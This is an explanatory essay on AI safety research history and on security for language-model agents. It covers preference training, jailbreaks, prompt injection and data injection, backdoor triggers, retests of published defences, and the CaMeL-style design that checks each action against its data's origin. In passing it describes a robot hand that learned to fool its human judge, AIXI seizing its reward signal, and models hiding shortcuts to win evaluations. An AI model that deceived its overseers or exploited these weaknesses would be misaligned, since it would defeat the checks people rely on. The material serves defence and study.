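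Amodei and colleagues also found that limiting information is a poor way to limit harm, as with a box that allows only yes-or-no answers. One measure of an agent's influence is how much information its actions can pass to its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not.

The paper's focus on accidents rather than attackers is documented, along with the reasons for it. The paper's effect on other people's research is harder to establish, but in 2016 it gave newcomers five problems they could start on with existing tools, whereas the containment papers listed requirements that no available software met.

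### How preference training works

In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published experiments in which a system learned a goal from people's choices, so nobody had to write the goal down.

1. **Collect comparisons.** A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. For a language model, these are two replies to the same request.
2. **Train a reward model.** This is a second model that gives each output a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.
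3. **Optimise.** The original model practises producing outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the payment agent drafts two replies, A and B, to a supplier who disputes an invoice, and the reward model scores them 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply a person chose. It is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, in which case training moves the scores closer together.

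The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 3 and 1. The reward model therefore learns that reply A is better than reply B, but not whether either is acceptable. The person comparing the replies has to choose one even if both are terrible.

In the third step, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those that people compared. If π₀(y) is the original probability of output y, training aims for a new probability π(y) that maximises

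average score − β × (distance from π₀),

where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best solution makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the agent originally wrote B four times as often as A, and these are its only two replies. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, and the agent now writes A 65 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5 the figure is 93 per cent. A lower β puts more trust in the reward model, including its mistakes.

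The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder. The method failed with a simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the person judging as if it had grasped it. The hand was a small example of the systems Soares had worried about in 2015, which learn to produce the observations people like.

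OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, people preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same basic method. Unlike containment, which makes a product somewhat less useful, this kind of safety research had made the product better.

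That gives companies a good reason to pay for preference training, and it probably explains much of the work on it after 2017. It doesn't explain the tilt towards values, which came earlier. The commercial motive also isn't evidence that the method is the best one for safety. People compared replies mostly by how helpful, truthful and harmless they seemed, and a model can produce replies that seem that way without having good goals.

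In many cases an AI now makes the comparisons used in preference training, following written principles that some developers call a constitution. Anthropic introduced this approach in December 2022. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It inverts the solution above. If π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), then r(y) equals β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when two outputs are compared, so they can be scored using the model's own probabilities.

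Developers also train models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. This again gives the model a written goal with loopholes, which lead to shortcuts like those Google's model took in the training run described earlier.

Bo and colleagues still call training on human feedback the field's most institutionalised way of involving people to find out what they value, and add that it treats people as a source of training signal rather than as a subject of research. By 2026 a model may have learned much of its behaviour from automatic tests and other models' judgements, so "learning from human preferences" describes only part of its training.

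### What the 2015 grants paid for

Security and machine learning are separate professions, with their own conferences and funding. If the separation mattered, we should see it in who received AI safety's first large round of grants. In that round, the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million.

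Eight of the 37 grants were mainly for work on human values, preferences or ethics, according to their published summaries. Three were mainly for formal verification, one for security and none for containment. The other 25 covered subjects such as forecasting, law, economics, teaching, and how to make AI systems detect gaps in their knowledge.

The only security grant went to Benjamin Rubinstein, for tools to test how attackers could evade a learning system or poison its training data. The verification grants included one to Andre Platzer, whose software had helped check an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Among the value projects, Stuart Russell and Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, while allowing for their mistakes. Russell pointed out that our failure to cure cancer shouldn't lead an AI to conclude that we don't care about it.

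Some projects could be classified differently. Adrian Weller planned to study AI agents that police other AI agents, perhaps by setting traps for them, which might count as a second security project. About three others could be added to the value group, including Bas Steunebrink's on keeping machines benevolent as they learn. But no reasonable way of sorting the list gives security close to a quarter of it, the share one might expect because security was one of the four problems in the 2015 priorities.

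The institute had published those priorities with its call for proposals, so it had invited security researchers to apply. The list of winners doesn't show whether few applied or reviewers rejected their proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why that funder added $1,186,000 to the round, but notes that the funder could not share the rejected proposals.

It does show that one funder, Open Philanthropy, saw promise, though with low confidence, in directions such as transparency, robustness in new situations, well-calibrated uncertainty and forecasting. It also thought early attempts at value learning might inform later work. Security wasn't among its examples. Open Philanthropy also reported that the length of the required proposals, the modest funding and pressure to keep budgets low may have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to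 withdraw. It thought this might be part of the reason that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Security could have been under-represented for the same reason, even if no one preferred research on values.

The circle of people was small. Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first-round applications. A year later he was one of two lead authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of his co-authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants in the round, and the paper acknowledges Christiano's. Another grant went to Long Ouyang to study how programs could infer what a user means from a literal request. In 2022 he was first author of the InstructGPT paper.

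Open Philanthropy disclosed many friendships and past jobs that linked its staff with applicants, including some at MIRI. It also judged that the review panel had based its decisions on quality and had not unduly favoured people already in AI safety. These connections help explain how value learning went from a grant to a product in seven years, but they are not evidence that anyone kept security researchers out.

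Research communities can stay apart for a long time. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared the two fields using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field, and 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between fields. These figures do not directly measure the separation between security and values research, because the study compared safety with ethics and included a conference on secure machine learning among its sources. Separate professions are a plausible cause of the imbalance in 2015, but the evidence is circumstantial.

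### Where the security topics went

Security remained in the field's plans. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote for a conference, lists it as one of five branches of research, alongside foundations, verification, validation and control. It has about three pages on security and about 19 on validation, which includes value alignment. Containment gets one paragraph, which recommends testing general AI in a confined environment before release, and designing the AI and its container together if nothing simpler works.

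The page counts partly reflect the sources Mallah had. He says the document borrows heavily from two MIRI agendas, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and from the institute's own earlier priorities. None of these came from computer security, although Yampolskiy was among those who gave feedback on the document. Mallah also calls technical protection against misuse by an AI's own operators "very underexplored".

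Four years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had no security branch. It divided the field by what researchers have to do, which scattered the security topics. Two of its four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a third, Nicholas Carlini, was known for breaking defences of machine-learning systems.

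| Topic | Place in 2017 | Place in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who fool a model | Security | Robustness |
| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Security | Monitoring |
| Attacks on the surrounding computers | Security | External safety |
| Containment | Security | No heading of its own |
| Learning human values | Validation | Alignment |

Attackers therefore received more attention in 2021 than in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left them to others. Containment lost its place. This fits the timing explanation fairly well, because by 2021 people could already attack machine-learning systems but still had little reason to contain them.

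Hendrycks and colleagues also gave a technical reason for not leaving AI safety to software engineers. They thought existing safety methods would not carry over well to trained models, just as methods for electromechanical machines had not carried over well to software. Engineers can divide an ordinary program into parts, read its instructions and fix a bug with a short patch. A trained model consists of numbers that nobody wrote, it has no clear parts, and its errors are hard to locate.

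Hendrycks and colleagues did apply one security idea to value learning. They wanted researchers to test learned reward functions regularly for loopholes and make them robust against adversaries, because an AI trained against a reward model has an incentive to find the model's mistakes, much as a malware writer looks for programs that a virus scanner will miss.

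## Are security and alignment the same problem?

Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed one idea from security for one part of alignment. Five years earlier, in 2016, Paul Christiano had made a much broader claim, that AI security and alignment were "basically the same" set of problems. He had once thought AI security was largely unrelated to alignment, which was then called "AI control", and he largely picked up his new view from someone at OpenAI.

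Christiano expected the technical failures of alignment to appear first as security failures. He also thought security was probably the best guide people already had to the way of thinking that alignment requires. He recommended talking about alignment in terms of security because security problems sound less exotic.

His main argument, in a longer essay accompanying the claim, was that adversaries will engineer hard situations that make AI systems fail. For example, an AI might one day persuade the person overseeing it to do something harmful. Outsiders will try to do the same first, and a defence against them should also help against the AI. Similarly, the payment agent might mistake a sentence in an ordinary email for an order, but the firm will probably discover this weakness through a criminal's prompt injection.

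### Attackers who are cleverer than the defenders

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, hoped that Christiano was wrong. Dai thought alignment might be out of reach if it literally required an AI to behave well on every input an adversary might choose. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. Developers can prove that it is secure, or they can find and fix its vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. A proof would need a formal definition of how clever the attacker is, which seemed very hard to write. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders, because that attacker will find one they missed.

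Christiano replied that no system has to withstand an attacker of unlimited ability, because such an attacker could always break in physically. He would be happy with security against adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. He saw only one promising method, adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause catastrophic failures and developers train the system to handle them. Dai answered that a red team may be unable to find some kinds of failure. People also have to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, and there may be catastrophes they wouldn't recognise.

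Christiano then proposed measuring security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. This differs from ordinary reliability because voting among copies of a model can reduce random errors but doesn't help with an input on which every copy fails. If a model gets a question wrong 10 per cent of the time at random, taking the majority answer from three independent copies reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. Taking the majority of three such majorities reduces it to 0.23 per cent, and a third round reduces it to about 0.0016 per cent.

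For those inputs, he wanted a process that multiplies the attacker's work each time developers apply it. He called this security amplification. If an attack takes an hour at first and each round doubles the work, the attack takes about a billion hours after 30 rounds. It would take only 31 hours if each round added an hour instead.

He suggested dividing each message among many copies of the AI, so that no copy reads the whole. If a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", for example, separate copies could each read one word and pass on a description of its meaning. An attacker would then have to get the copies to assemble the phrase themselves, even though they vary their wording at random. It is less clear that this helps against an argument that is more persuasive than it should be, because at some point a copy has to judge the argument.

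Christiano said from the start that the process would not remove weaknesses introduced by training, and later added that dividing up messages can't work on its own. So Dai's worry never got a full answer. But the worry is compatible with the claim that security and alignment are the same problem. If they are the same, and security against a cleverer opponent is unattainable, then alignment faces the same difficulty.

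### What to want, and when to fail

Another participant in the 2016 debate thought some alignment problems have no counterpart in security. Security engineers write down only a few general principles, but an AI that acts on people's behalf may need to know in detail what they value. The participant feared that if researchers got used to thinking of alignment as security, they would forget these other problems.

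Christiano replied that a gap between an AI's values and people's is most likely to cause trouble in a situation that someone has built to exploit it. He agreed that this was not much like the security problems of the day. He also doubted that an AI would need a detailed account of human values at first, and thought it mattered more that AI systems act effectively while leaving people in control of what they do later. The participant doubted that people could keep such control over an AI powerful enough to protect them from other AIs unless its values were already fully defined.

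They never settled the point about control, but the participant was right that security leaves something out. The payment agent, for instance, can't learn from its list of approved accounts what the firm would want done with the money.

Some failures appear without any attacker. Within a year of the debate, a simulated robot hand in Christiano's own experiments learned to fool the person judging it. His prediction that alignment failures would show up first in security looks much more accurate for failures that outsiders can trigger, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

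A third participant agreed that many alignment problems would show up first as security problems but saw an important exception, because an AI can respond to triggers that outsiders can't easily find or reproduce. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when its input contains a certain password of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords, so an attacker trying a billion a second would need about 600 billion years to try them all, while the AI only has to recognise the right one when it appears. The trigger could also be an event. A payment agent with the goal of acquiring money might wait until the firm's balance passes ten million dollars, which a criminal sending it test emails can't easily fake.

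The same participant pointed out that Christiano's argument assumes no single AI suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest. If one did, there might be no period in which attacks by outsiders gave people warning.

In 2016 this participant couldn't think of a realistic way for an attacker to plant a hidden password in an AI, but this is now a standard worry in security. Someone who poisons a model's training data may be able to leave a backdoor that only a chosen phrase activates, a risk that NIST lists. The hidden trigger is therefore a security problem as well, which supports Christiano's claim that the two sets of problems largely coincide, but not his claim about which comes first. Testers who don't know the phrase will see a well-behaved model, whether a criminal planted the trigger or the model acquired it by accident in training.

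### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, gave the security engineer's way of thinking its usual name, the security mindset. Engineers normally think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card to mail in for the ants. The friend was surprised that a company would mail ants to a customer, but Schneier was more interested that it would mail live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

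MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky between a fictional security professional and a philanthropist, distinguishes two levels of skill in securing a system. People with ordinary paranoia imagine attacks and block them. People with the full security mindset also look for assumptions that the system's safety depends on, and redesign the system so that it no longer needs them.

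He explained the difference with a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk. Then she encrypts it, but the computer needs the key to check passwords, so she has to hide the key too. She could encrypt that key and hide a second one, and continue until she had hidden seven, but this adds little because an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven.

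The better solution is to store only H(p), where p is the password and H is a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone types a password, the computer applies H and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals H(p) and types it in can't log in, because the computer will calculate H(H(p)), which doesn't match. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

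Yudkowsky would still protect a file of hashed passwords, in case someone breaks the hash function or a user has chosen an easily guessed password. He objected to relying on many weak defences with no strong one among them. Extra complications can even make a system weaker. The designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the message more, but it also prevented the machine from ever encrypting a letter as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

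Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When told that an AI was unlikely to improve that fast, he replied that developers shouldn't have to guess. They could measure the improvement and have the system suspend itself beyond a set amount until a person approved. For the same reason, he preferred a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones. The firm's list of approved accounts, for example, blocks a criminal's new account without anyone having to foresee it.

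Even with the automatic pause, developers have to trust the measurement. This is better than trusting a guess about how fast a future AI will improve, because they can test a measuring instrument in advance but not the guess.

### One input in 10²³⁰⁰

Yudkowsky used a calculation to show why testing with ordinary inputs is not enough. Suppose a system takes one-kilobyte inputs. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the system misbehave. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. Testing a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would cover about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs and would almost certainly miss all the bad ones.

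An intelligent attacker learns from each attempt instead of choosing inputs at random. In the ideal case, each attempt would rule out half of the remaining inputs. Narrowing 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs down to the 10¹⁰⁰ bad ones would then take about 7,640 attempts, since 2⁷⁶⁴⁰ is about 10²³⁰⁰. At a billion attempts a second, the search would last about eight millionths of a second.

Real attackers learn less from each attempt, and how much they learn greatly affects their chances of success. Guessing a hashed password teaches them almost nothing, because a guess with one wrong letter fails as completely as a random one. The AI with a hidden password is hard to test for the same reason.

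Yudkowsky's security professional explains that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that searches hard for a particular result can push a system into unusual states that its designers never considered, whether or not the process is malicious. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward, and Hutter imagined that its creators would control the reward signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal, which would require neither malice nor a bug.

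Even a simple search can have this effect. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one bad reply in every 1,000 that a language model writes. A user who gets a single reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one of these. If the developers instead generate 1,000 replies and show the user the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The language model is unchanged, but choosing the highest score favours the replies that the reward model overrates.

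*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment methods use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a main system, and that these methods fail if the main system can exploit the helper. For training on a learned reward, the essay rates the main system's ability to exploit the helper as medium, its incentive to do so as high, and the overall risk as high. The attacker may be just the ordinary training process, which the essay calls "relatively stupid". That process rewards the main system partly for exploiting the helper.

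On this view, the robot hand was a security failure after all. Christiano's claim is easier to defend if any search for weaknesses counts as an attack, but it is also less informative, because it then covers cases that differ in an important way. Unlike a bank, which can't control what burglars look for, AI developers choose what their training process searches for, so they can try to change the search as well as strengthen whatever it is searching through.

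### Does machine learning behave like software under attack?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to training AI because machine learning behaves in its own odd ways. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or add together the changes from training it separately on two tasks to get a model that does both. Making a model bigger often makes it more robust. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol so freely would probably produce nonsense or a serious security flaw.

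Pope also thought that training lacks the adaptive opponent that makes security so hard. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to get round it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 times out of 100 doesn't lose effectiveness in this way, since nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. He agreed that users attack finished models, but noted that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. People aren't perfectly robust either, since enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly. Pope thought perfect robustness mattered less than whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations.

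His point about opponents is a good one, but selection can bring the problem back. If a company trains 20 models with his 99 per cent method, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one has bad values (1 − 0.99²⁰). Suppose the company releases whichever model scores best on its tests, and a model with bad values always scores best because it hides its shortcuts. Then the company also has about an 18 per cent chance of releasing a bad model.

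The odd behaviour of machine learning is weaker evidence. It shows that models tolerate disruption, but a system can tolerate a lot of disruption and still be easy to break on purpose. Carlini, who has written with Hendrycks and is known for breaking such systems, gave an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. A model correctly recognised a picture of a tabby cat, but after a barely visible change to the picture, the model was 99 per cent confident that it showed guacamole.

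Such attacks are easy because the attacker gets excellent feedback. Developers train a model by calculating how a small change to each of its internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusting those numbers to reduce the errors. An attacker with a copy of the model can do the same calculation for each pixel of a picture and change the pixels to increase the errors. Carlini showed how he had broken a defence presented that year at a leading security conference. The defended model classified 92 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and the designers' own attack raised its accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

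Carlini said that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years, with very limited progress. Alignment looked harder to him, because nobody has a formula for whether a reply explains how to build a bomb. He could check a new defence for an image classifier in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to check one for a language model. He therefore advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that required solving his field's problem first. Carlini has long experience in security, and his concern is close to Dai's.

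Carlini still thought adversaries were useful for estimating the worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is unlikely to deceive them by chance. This reasoning works in only one direction, since a model that an expert can break may still behave well in ordinary use. It also assumes that the expert can trigger the failure, which isn't true of an AI that fails only when given a hidden password.

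Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that people would need security against a powerful AI working against them, but he thought it strange to plan for one because "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He made this argument in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post that contrasts making AI useful with making it secure. Shah wanted AI systems that try to do what people want. If that failed, he would limit their power or not build them, and try to secure a hostile AI only as a last resort. A detector for systems that were turning hostile would have to be very reliable, but it would not have to withstand a determined attack.

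Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid creating an opponent, which is why he made an AI's goals the first line of defence. He disagreed with Shah and Pope about how easy that would be. One reader told Pope that even if the training process doesn't think, the AI it produces will, and that most choices of training goal and data would give that AI the wrong aims. If that is right, developers need the security mindset when they decide what to train for, before there is any AI to defend against. Shah's optimism depended on AI improving gradually, so that failures short of catastrophe would show people what they had overlooked. He said he would be much less optimistic if AI improved in a sudden jump.

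### Can people learn it?

Schneier thought cryptography or safecracking was much easier to teach than the security mindset. Teachers have made some progress in teaching ordinary paranoia. One professor set an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. Yudkowsky had no comparable method for teaching the deeper skill and suspected that many people would never acquire it.

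In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the philanthropist asks for help with a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. Its boss doesn't worry about thieves, because he doesn't plan to program the drones to give money away. The security professional puts the odds against a secure product at a million to one. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but that only raises the chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 per cent chance to about 47 per cent. She concludes that advice is wasted on a project that starts so badly, and that the investors probably couldn't recognise a better boss.

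One reader objected that Yudkowsky gave no good reason to think the skill was innate, and a defender of the dialogue conceded that he "hasn't given much evidence". The same reader asked whether the professional could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. Someone who distrusts assumptions should also distrust an error rate of one in a million. The reader also pointed out that PayPal's founders hadn't expected fraud to be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. Another reader described a medical equipment company that put one of its developers in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could tell good consultants from bad ones.

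The critical reader also thought the dialogue made security look harder than it is. Yudkowsky's professional insists that developers must build every part an attacker can reach, and everything connected to it, to the same high standard. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, avoids much of this by running programs in separate compartments, so security depends mainly on the small piece of software that keeps them apart. Others replied that Qubes works because its designers made security a main goal from the start, and that information can still leak between compartments through the timing of their work.

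The reader saw a similar pessimism among alignment researchers, and called it "learned helplessness". They seemed to dismiss any idea that someone could explain in under five minutes. This is a danger of the security mindset, because researchers who reject every plan in which they can find a flaw will reject all of them, including those that would make a dangerous system somewhat safer. Engineers hash passwords even though this doesn't make a computer perfectly secure.

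Yudkowsky suggested writing down why you think a system is safe, listing the factual assumptions, and asking whether you believe them, although he doubted this would work. The list at least gives other people something to check. For the payment agent, the first assumption might be that only the finance manager can add an account to the approved list. The firm can check in a few minutes whether the agent's own login can also add one.

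## Do trained values hold up against attackers?

Preference training teaches a model to behave well on requests similar to those for which people compared responses, but attackers look for other kinds of requests. Early work on value learning contained little about attackers. Soares worried much more about an AI that deceives its operator than about a stranger who deceives the AI, and in the original off-switch game nobody could forge the person's approval.

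The two main attacks on a well-trained model are jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

### From altered pictures to chatbots

In 2013 two research groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, described the weakness that made an image classifier label Carlini's picture of a tabby cat as guacamole. Researchers call inputs altered to cause such errors adversarial examples.

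Safety researchers often assumed that this weakness would disappear as AI became more capable, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay's main counterexample is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go should have been a favourable case for the assumption, because Go programs are trained to withstand an opponent.

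Making a model more robust also tends to worsen its ordinary performance. One leading method from 2022, which had mathematical guarantees against small changes to a picture, classified 84 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Models without such guarantees had reached that accuracy four years earlier. The essay gave a 20 per cent chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35 per cent chance that nobody ever would.

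People began jailbreaking ChatGPT soon after its release. In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues published one of the first systematic studies of why jailbreaks work, and attributed them to two features of training. Models are trained both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write prompts that make these goals conflict. Refusal training also covers fewer situations than the model can handle, so in some situations the model can help with a harmful request but hasn't learned to refuse it.

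Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks in the same year. Their method needed 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to produce one short attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that skilled people still routinely do better than such methods.

### Twelve defences, retested

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But developers commonly test such defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who adapts to the defence and learns from each failure.

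| Kind of defence | How it should work | Attacks that succeeded in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Reminds the model which text to obey | Over 95 per cent |
| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to resist similar ones | 96 to 100 per cent |
| A separate detector | Screens out suspicious text | 71 per cent for one, over 90 per cent for three |
| A hidden check | Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | 95 per cent for one, every case for the other |

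Meta SecAlign, one of the trained models, let through 2 per cent of attacks in the standard test and 96 per cent in the retest. The retest rate is for attackers who can keep adjusting their attempts, so it doesn't mean that 96 out of 100 ordinary malicious emails would work. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Counting a defence as broken if any one of hundreds of people gets through is harsh, but it is the right standard for a firm whose inbox is open to everyone.

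*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another retest, in which adaptive attackers tried eight prompt-injection defences and got past each one more than half the time. It adds that the defences that hold up tend to depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

### Orders without a signature

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream proves who wrote which part. For the payment agent, the stream contains the developer's rules, the manager's request, the emails in the inbox and the results of the agent's earlier actions.

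Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, write this down formally. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, such as the sender's address as the mail system recorded it, and U the untrusted data, such as the body of an email. An attacker adds some text A to the untrusted part. The usual kind of prompt injection succeeds when

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U),

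which means that the model responds almost as if the attacker's text had been among its instructions.

Developers put markers between the parts of the input, but the markers are also text, and only training makes the model respect them. Databases once had a similar problem with commands hidden in text that people typed into forms. Programmers could fix it because a database follows exact rules about where a command begins and ends, but a language model has no such rules.

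A keyed code like Alice's would give only limited protection. The supplier could sign its emails, and the firm's mail program could check the signatures. But once an email is in the stream, "signature valid" is just more text for the model to process. The signature also proves only who sent the email, and even a genuine supplier has no right to give the agent orders. Yampolskiy's early work on authentication was about identifying which program had produced an output. The payment agent similarly needs to identify who wrote each sentence it reads, and it needs a rule about what each author may ask for.

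Choi and colleagues then describe a second kind of injection, in which

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U).

In these attacks, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data. For example, it might take part of an email's body for the mail system's record of who sent it. The agent still does the job its user gave it, but with false facts, so it has no instruction from the attacker to refuse. In tests by Choi and colleagues, strong defences let through at most 0.7 per cent of planted instructions, but up to 50 per cent of these attacks. The researchers also demonstrated the problem in commercial agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged their reports.

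### Teaching a model whom to obey

One response is to train the model to rank its sources of instruction. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer sets an order of authority. The developer's own rules come first and the user's requests second, while text from emails, web pages and other outside sources has no authority at all.
2. The developer collects examples in which the sources conflict, such as an email that tells the agent to ignore its user.
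3. Training rewards the model for following the higher source and treating the lower one as information.

This keeps the agent flexible. The payment agent can still read a supplier's email about a late delivery and hold back the payment, because it treats the email as information. The firm doesn't have to write rules for every case, and it pays nothing for the training if the model's developer has already done it.

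But the model has to work out the source of each passage from the text before it can apply the ranking. Meta SecAlign and StruQ, another defence in the retest, both train a model to follow its instructions and ignore any in the data. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their successful attacks on trained defences like these presented their text as coming from a higher authority.

Ranking instructions also does little to stop the second kind of injection. An invoice with a false account number contains no instruction, so a model that ranks instructions perfectly could still pay it.

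### Limiting what the agent can do

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts from the assumption that a model may fall for the attacker's text. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which has four steps:

1. **Plan.** A planning model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out what the agent will do.
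2. **Read.** A second model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, and can only hand back the items that the program asks for, such as a name or an account number.
3. **Label.** The software that runs the program labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. A value that depends on untrusted data is untrusted too.
4. **Check.** Before each action, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the labels and allows or refuses the action.

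Suppose the manager asks the payment agent to pay this month's invoices, and one email contains a hidden instruction to send the money to a new account. The instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never sees it. It may fool the reading model into returning the thief's account number, but that number is labeled as coming from an email, and the policy can block payments to it. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't change the model, so the check also works with a commercial model that the firm can't retrain.

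Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for payments:

always: send money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted).

Our firm would find this rule too strict. Strangers write the invoices, so the amounts on them are untrusted and the agent could never pay one. The firm could instead take the account from its approved list and the amount from its own purchase orders, and use the invoice only as a sign that payment is due. A forged invoice could then make the firm pay a real supplier too early, which is a much smaller problem.

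CaMeL checks each action as it comes up, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job. CaMeLoT adds a check of the complete plan before anything happens. The firm could use it to reject any plan that sends more than $10,000 without first getting the manager's approval. Nikolaou and colleagues tried seven deliberately unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, most of them chosen because CaMeL could not catch them. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. In a further test, CaMeLoT also caught the plan when a user in a hurry told the agent to skip an approval, so the firm's rule can protect it from its own staff as well as from criminals.

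### What the limits cost

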